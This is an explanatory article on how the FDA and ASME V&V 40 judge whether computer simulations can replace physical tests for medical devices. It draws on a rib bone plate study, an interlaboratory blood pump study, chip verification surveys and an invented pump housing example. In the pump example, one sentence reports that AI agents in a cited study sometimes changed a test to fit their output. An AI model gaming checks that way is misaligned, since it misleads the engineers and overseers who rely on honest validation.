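Medical device makers often ask a regulator to accept a simulation in place of a physical test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it judges such requests in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). This guidance builds on ASME's V&V 40 standard, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018). Under the standard, the evidence a model needs depends on how heavily a decision relies on the model and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

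### The question, the use and the risk

The FDA's procedure has nine steps. The manufacturer first states the *question of interest*, which must be a narrow question about the real world. Pathmanathan (2024), the FDA scientist who presented the guidance, rejects "Is the device safe?" as too broad. His example of a good question is whether an implant will resist cracking under repeated loads in the worst expected conditions. Second, the manufacturer describes the *context of use*: what the model covers, how its outputs will help answer the question, and whether bench, animal or clinical tests will also help.

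The third step rates the *model risk*, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision and then to harm. The rating combines *model influence*, how much the answer depends on the simulation compared with other evidence, and *decision consequence*, how much harm a wrong answer would do. Neither depends on how good the simulation is, so a manufacturer can lower the model risk by adding a physical test but not by refining the model. A better model only helps to meet the requirements for that level of risk.

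In the next three steps, the manufacturer plans the evidence. The FDA recommends showing that the software solves its equations correctly, estimating the numerical error, and comparing the model with real data or showing in some other way that it reproduces real behaviour. The manufacturer also chooses how rigorous each activity will be, such as whether to test one physical sample, several, or enough for statistical analysis. It then argues, before doing the work, that the planned evidence will be enough. The last three steps are to carry out the plan, judge whether the results are adequate, and write a report.

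There is no formula for deciding from all this whether a simulation can stand in for a test. At an FDA webinar in January 2024, staff explained that the decision often rests on a written justification and is sometimes subjective. Asked whether a device in the highest US risk class could win approval on simulations alone, a reviewer said it could in theory, but called it "a hard road to travel".

Slides from IMAG, a US government group for biomedical modelling, advise redefining the context of use if the planned evidence can't be obtained. A simulation that can't replace a test may still show what to test. ASME (2026) published a worked example in which a model identifies the worst-case size of a knee implant's base plate for a fatigue test. Whether a simulation can replace a test can also depend on which property of a device is being assessed. *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical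 aortic valves* says that simulations may fully replace other tests of how well a valve lets blood through, but that assessments of clotting and blood damage should combine simulations with experiments.

Car makers and their suppliers have a similar scheme. A technical paper from the industry association prostep ivip (2024) also rates a simulation by its influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. Its later white paper, prostep ivip (2025), gives decision-makers a qualitative credibility level for each simulation shared between companies. The association presents this as a step towards a full standard. It is an industry recommendation, not a rule for approving vehicles.

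### One bone plate, two uses

Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, applied V&V 40 to a titanium plate that surgeons screw onto a broken rib. They considered two uses of the same model. In the first, the simulation would be the only evidence that plates with 10 or 12 holes are as strong as the existing plate with eight. In the second, it would support physical tests of curved plates. They rated the consequence as medium for both uses because a broken plate could mean another operation. The model had more influence in the first use, so they allowed an error of 5% there and 10% in the second.

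In the physical test, each plate rested on two rollers while two more pressed down on it. The table compares the simulation with the average results for four flat plates and for five curved plates mounted each way up.

| Plate | Error in stiffness | Error in force at yield | Error in force at 10 mm displacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | +2.2% | +2.6% | −4.8% |
| Curved, concave | +6.8% | +6.3% | +3.1% |
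| Curved, convex | +1.2% | +7.0% | +2.1% |

The flat plate met the 5% limit. The curved plates met the 10% limit but would have missed the 5% one. They also varied more among themselves, so part of their larger error may be due to chance.

The way Park and Lee set the friction between plate and rollers offers another explanation. They tried six values and kept the one that best matched the flat-plate measurements. The highest value would have made the predicted yield force 11% too high. The FDA reserves "validation" for comparisons with data not used to build the model. By that definition, the flat-plate result is partly calibration, a practice that Oreskes and colleagues criticised in groundwater modelling. The largest errors occurred with the curved plates, which were a more independent test.

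For the longer plates, the simulation unsurprisingly predicted changes of less than 0.2%, because the rollers stay the same distance apart and bend the same short stretch regardless of plate length. Park and Lee did not physically test the longer plates. They conclude that the simulation would need a physical test before it could serve as stand-alone evidence, even though they had assigned it that role.

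### Blind predictions of a blood pump

A simulation can agree with a test to within 5% on one output and still have large errors in others. FDA researchers and their partners built a simple blood pump, measured it at six operating conditions and invited outside groups to predict the results without seeing them. Ponnaluri, Hariharan and colleagues report on the 24 simulations submitted in *Comparison of Interlaboratory Computational Simulations of Flow and Blood Damage*. Every participant received the pump's geometry, the fluid's properties and the inlet flow, and chose their own software and settings.

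No participant accurately predicted both pressure and velocity at all six conditions. Accuracy did not depend strongly on how fine the mesh was, so an agent that refined its mesh until the answer stopped changing could still have been far off.

One participant predicted the blood damage correctly at every condition but got the pressure and velocity wrong. Errors in the simulated flow and in the damage formula presumably cancelled, and they might not cancel in a pump with a different shape. Ponnaluri and colleagues therefore recommend validating the intermediate quantities as well as the final one, across the whole range of operating conditions.

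Simulations of simpler shapes do not always match experiments either. *FDA's Nozzle Numerical Simulation Challenge* reports that in an earlier FDA study of flow through a small nozzle, simulations from 28 groups differed considerably from one another and from the experiments.

### How often the first chip works

Chip designers simulate far more than most engineers, because correcting a finished chip means manufacturing a new version. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, found in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported success with the first version manufactured, down from 14.4% in 2024. Flaherty gives earlier figures of 32% for 2020 and 24% for 2022 in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*.

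These figures count respondents rather than chips, and 5% of the 320 people working on custom chips is 16 people. The survey also had especially strong participation from projects on processors and AI accelerators. For these reasons, the figures don't give a failure rate for chips in general.

Comparisons over time are uncertain too. According to *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), Siemens EDA recruited people from industry lists until 2022 and through a sample provider from 2024, so part of the drop between 2022 and 2024 may reflect a change in who answered. The 2024 and 2026 surveys should be easier to compare. However, the company's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes the 2024 sample as drawn from industry lists, which contradicts the later account.

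Even with these reservations, first chips evidently often need revision after passing extensive checks. Errors in logic and function remain a major cause. A simulator can reproduce digital logic almost exactly, so these errors mostly come from untested cases or wrong specifications, as in ordinary software. Respondents also blamed firmware, security, power, clocks and timing. *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) adds that a product can fail when its parts interact under real conditions, even if every block is correct and every planned check passes. Siemens EDA does not claim to know which recent changes in chip design caused the drop.

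The success rate can be low even when each check is good, because one serious mistake is enough to require a new version. Suppose a chip has 1,000 features, each with a 99.8% chance of being correct after simulation, and mistakes are independent. The chance that all are correct is 0.998^1000, or about 14%. With 1,500 features of the same quality, it is about 5%. Growing complexity could therefore produce a drop of this size even if designers checked each feature as well as before.

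AI is already part of this work. In *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), Siemens EDA reports that 82.8% of 604 respondents, including those working on reprogrammable chips, used AI beyond pilot projects. Writing tests was among the leading uses. Only 9.0% said AI was broadly integrated into their checking.

### An illustration: a thinner pump housing

In an invented example, an agent proposes thinning the wall of a cast aluminium pump housing from 4 mm to 3 mm. In its simulation, the peak stress beside the outlet rises from 90 to 120 megapascals (MPa) at the highest operating pressure, 20 bar. The metal bends permanently at 150 MPa, so the agent reports that the new design passes.

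Under the medical-device procedure, the company would first have to write down a specific question, such as "Will housings with a nominal 3 mm wall, cast at our usual foundry, hold 20 bar at 60 °C without bending permanently?" "Is the thinner housing strong enough?" is too vague because it leaves out details such as the foundry and the temperature, either of which could change the answer.

The context of use depends on what the company plans to do next. If it will go straight into production, the simulation is the only evidence and its influence is high. If it will first pressurise some thin-walled housings, the influence is lower. The consequence depends on where the pump will work. A leak of hot acid beside a walkway could injure someone, while a leak of cold water might only stop a production line for an afternoon. (Stopped production still counts, since *In silico trials* includes lost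 company revenue among the adverse outcomes.)

Suppose the pump carries cold water and the company hopes to skip the pressure test. It rates the influence as high and the consequence as low, which it combines into a medium risk, and it allows an error of 10%, the limit Park and Lee used at that level. It then plans three kinds of evidence:

- The agent runs its software on a plain cylinder under pressure, for which engineers know the exact answer.
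- It refines the mesh beside the outlet until the peak stress settles.
- A technician glues strain gauges beside the outlet of several existing 4 mm housings, pressurises them and compares the readings with the simulation.

Someone other than the agent should set the 10% limit before the measurements arrive, since agents in Hamdi and colleagues' study sometimes changed a test to fit their output. Someone should also check the input file. V&V 40 treats mistakes by the person running the software as a separate item called *use error*. Park and Lee addressed it by having colleagues review the main inputs and outputs.

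Suppose the simulated stress is 8% lower than the measured stress. The model has met its target, but the company still has to judge whether the evidence supports the decision. Pathmanathan advises comparing the predictions with the safety threshold at this step. The walls the foundry casts can be up to 0.5 mm thinner than the drawing specifies, and stress is roughly inversely proportional to wall thickness. The table gives the peak stress in MPa.

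| | 4 mm wall | 3 mm wall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As simulated | 90 | 120 |
| Corrected for the 8% error | 98 | 130 |
| Wall 0.5 mm too thin | 103 | 144 |
| Both | 112 | **157** |

Neither problem alone takes the new housing past 150 MPa, but together they do. The old housing had enough spare metal to tolerate both. The company should therefore reject the proposal in its present form, even though the agent's simulation is accurate enough by the agreed standard.

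It could choose a nominal wall of 3.5 mm, which brings the worst figure down to 130 MPa. It could keep the 3 mm wall, scan every casting with ultrasound and reject the thin ones. Or it could change the context of use, have the foundry cast a few housings at the thinnest permitted wall, and base the decision on a pressure test. The simulation would still help in choosing where to put the gauges. The pressure test could also reveal problems that a stress simulation leaves out, such as water seeping through a porous casting or a seal lifting as the thinner wall flexes.

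### Guidance for AI models

The FDA has proposed a similar procedure for AI. Its nonbinding January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, covers AI models whose outputs serve as evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. According to the Digital Medicine Society's summary, the procedure has seven steps, which begin with the question and the context of use and rate risk by the same two factors.

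The device guidance covers only models based on physical principles and excludes stand-alone machine learning. FDA staff at the webinar recommended that, when a simulator combines equations with a learned component, the two parts be assessed separately as far as possible.

A company could treat the pump agent in a similar way. The stress simulation is physics-based, so V&V 40 suits it. But the agent also chose the simulation's settings, and the strain-gauge tests validate the simulation only with the settings used for those tests. For the next housing, the company can lock those settings and let the agent change only the wall thickness, or have someone check each new input file.
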